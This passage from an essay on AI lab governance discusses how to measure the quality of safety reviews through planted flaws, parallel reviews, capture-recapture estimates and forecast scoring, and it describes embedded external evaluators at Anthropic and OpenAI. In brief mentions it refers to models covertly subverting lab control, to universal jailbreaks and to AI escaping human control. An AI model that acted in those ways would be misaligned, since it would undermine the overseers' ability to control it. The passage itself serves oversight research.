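Where the lab plants the flaw also matters. Putting a false sentence in a finished report tests only the people who read it. Switching off a filter in an isolated copy of the system, then letting staff prepare the file as usual, tests the whole process, including the people who gather the evidence. Such a test might have exposed a weakness like Anthropic's classifier gap.

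### Giving one case to both arrangements

In a parallel review, the central panel and the team's reviewers judge the same real case without seeing each other's verdict. Real cases avoid the artificiality of planted flaws, but few of them are dangerous. If a lab has 200 cases a year, 10 of them dangerous, and duplicates 20 at random, it will include one dangerous case on average. Even if it duplicated all 200, it would need 12 years to collect 120 dangerous cases. The lab can collect them faster by choosing cases close to a threshold, but the results then apply only to hard cases.

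METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are a public example of a second group judging the same question. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. It thought the staff survey Anthropic cited was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review, so the comparison was not blind.

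In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A log that recorded only that both groups judged the risk low would have omitted this second, more useful finding, so a lab should compare the groups' detailed findings as well as their overall conclusions.

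When the two groups disagree, at least one of them is usually wrong, but someone has to run a further test or wait for events to find out which. Reviewers who know their verdict won't count may also not try very hard. Following the stricter verdict until somebody resolves the disagreement would make both verdicts count, but it would cause more delays.

### Estimating what both groups missed

If both groups list the problems they find before they talk to each other, the lab can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many problems neither group found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

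Suppose the panel finds 12 problems, the team finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The team found 6 of the panel's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all problems. Its 15 would then be half of the total, so the total is about 30. In general,

N = (a × b) / m

where a and b are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of problems on both. The two groups found 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 different problems, so they both missed about 9.

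The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard calculation puts the total between the 21 already found and about 39. A single decision about matching also changes the estimate considerably. If someone decides that two similar findings are different problems, m falls to 5 and the estimate rises to 36.

The formula assumes that one group is no more likely to find a problem if the other group found it. A shared blind spot breaks this assumption. If neither group can detect 10 further problems, perhaps because the tests never covered them, their lists don't change and the estimate stays at 30, but the true total is 40 and the groups missed 19.

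The estimate is also too low if some problems are easier to see than others. Suppose there are 20 easy problems, each of which either group has a 60 percent chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each of which either group has a 10 percent chance of finding. Each group will find about 14 problems, with 7.4 in common on average. The formula then gives a total of about 26, although there are 40. Nearly all the overlap comes from the easy problems, and it makes it look as if few problems remain.

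The estimate can also be too high, for two reasons. Specialists who look at different parts of a system will have few findings in common, even if together they have found nearly everything. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two groups seldom raise the same one. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two sets of reviewers raised 23 and 22 ethics flags, with 3 in common. That would imply 169 papers with ethical problems, but the figure probably reflects reviewers' differing standards more than the papers themselves.

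The calculation takes almost no extra work once a lab has run a parallel review. If both groups examined the whole case and someone has confirmed the problems, the estimate works best as a minimum. A lab that gets an estimate of 9 should assume at least 9 problems remain.

### Scoring reviewers' forecasts

A lab can also ask each reviewer to write down how likely a specific bad outcome is, then check after release whether it happened. One standard measure, the Brier score, is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who gives a 20 percent chance that outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within 30 days scores 0.64 if they do and 0.04 if they don't.

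If this happens after 20 percent of releases, someone who always writes "20 percent" will average 0.16. A reviewer shows insight into particular models only by doing better than that.

This takes each reviewer a few minutes per case, and someone has to decide whether each event happened. Severe harm is too rare for this to test forecasts of it directly, so the questions should cover more frequent problems, such as jailbreaks, emergency rollbacks and specific kinds of complaints. Skill at predicting jailbreaks may not carry over to predicting severe harm.

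Good reviewers can also score badly. If a reviewer predicts a problem and the team fixes the model, the problem never occurs and the forecast looks wrong. If the panel blocks the model, there is no outcome to score. Reviewers should therefore make one forecast for the version they received and another for the version they approved, and the lab should keep testing some blocked models in isolation.

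OpenAI's deployment simulation applies the same idea to a model's behaviour. Before release, the company simulates use of the model and forecasts how it will behave, then compares the forecast with the model's behaviour after release. This method suits frequent problems, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which it could have measured if someone had thought to track it.

Rare problems are harder to detect in simulation. If a dangerous behaviour never appears in 100,000 simulated conversations, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate at about 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 cases in a billion real conversations. Simulations also can't include uses that customers haven't invented yet. Reviewers could make forecasts before and after seeing the simulation's results, which would show whether their judgement adds anything to the simulation.

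### Who outside the lab can check

All these methods rely on the lab to grade itself honestly. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late to catch incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself.

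Since October, outside evaluators have started working inside the two largest labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team has six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The White House accord promises auditors at six companies.

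| Who | What they examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Its assessments, with redactions that Anthropic can require |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert OpenAI's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, less confidential details |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitors | Its findings, less confidential details |
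| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Lessons as the work proceeds |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company's safety controls | Not specified in the December commitments |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company can't veto METR's reports, and METR may say whether redactions affected its findings. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other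 developers move faster.

OpenAI's assessors work within narrower limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, and says its access is not "employee-like". Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the complete report.

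Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. He also thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the published scopes at OpenAI mentions release proposals that reviewers rejected, that teams never referred for review, or that executives approved over an objection. Transluce will see safety case documents, a large number of transcripts and selected tests, all of which are evidence about models. It can request more and will publicly report any requests OpenAI declines, so asking for the file on every overruled objection would be informative even if OpenAI refused.

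Overruled warnings may be especially hard to publish because people often give them in conversation. Apollo Research can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

At Anthropic, employee-like access may let METR find rejected and overruled cases if ordinary staff can see the records. It helps less with cases that no team referred, since those may have no file.

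The accord's auditors are the least certain of the three groups. The companies have agreed to hire them by December 31, but Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the end of January. The accord may also add fewer new checkers than it seems, because Anthropic and OpenAI have linked their existing evaluators to it.

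Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a good objection to asking auditors to certify that a model is safe, but it applies much less to a claim such as "our panel found 84 of 120 planted flaws". An auditor could check that claim this year by planting another 120 flaws and counting how many the panel finds.

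If auditors found that a panel was weak, someone would still need to act on the finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### The records a comparison needs

A lab that wanted to compare its central panel with its teams would have to keep the following:

- every change to a model, its instructions, tools or filters, including the changes that nobody referred, with the exact version
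- who reviewed each change, which referral rule applied, and who decided that it did or didn't
- each reviewer's verdict, forecast and list of problems, written before any discussion
- what the team changed in response, so that a repaired model counts as a catch
- the final decision, with the name and reasons of anyone who overruled the reviewers
- the hours of review and days of delay
- problems found in the following year, by whom, and whether the reviewers had the evidence to foresee them
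- later tests of a sample of blocked models, to find the false alarms

Most of these entries are already in a lab's code history, messages and incident logs, but reviewers record their first judgements only if someone asks for them at the time.

Even complete records would be misleading if the panel reviewed the hard cases and the teams reviewed the easy ones. The teams would appear to miss fewer failures because their cases contained fewer. The cleanest way to avoid this is to assign some borderline cases to the panel or the teams at random. This is reasonable for updates that the lab can reverse, but for a release that could cause severe harm, the lab should have both review it separately and compare their findings.

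A single lab with 10 dangerous cases a year, split evenly between the two arrangements, would also need 24 years to collect 120 for each, even if it eventually recognised every dangerous case. Six similar labs that kept the same records could collect that many in four years. The labs are unlikely to show one another their overruled warnings, but they might let a shared evaluator count them. METR already works inside two of the six.
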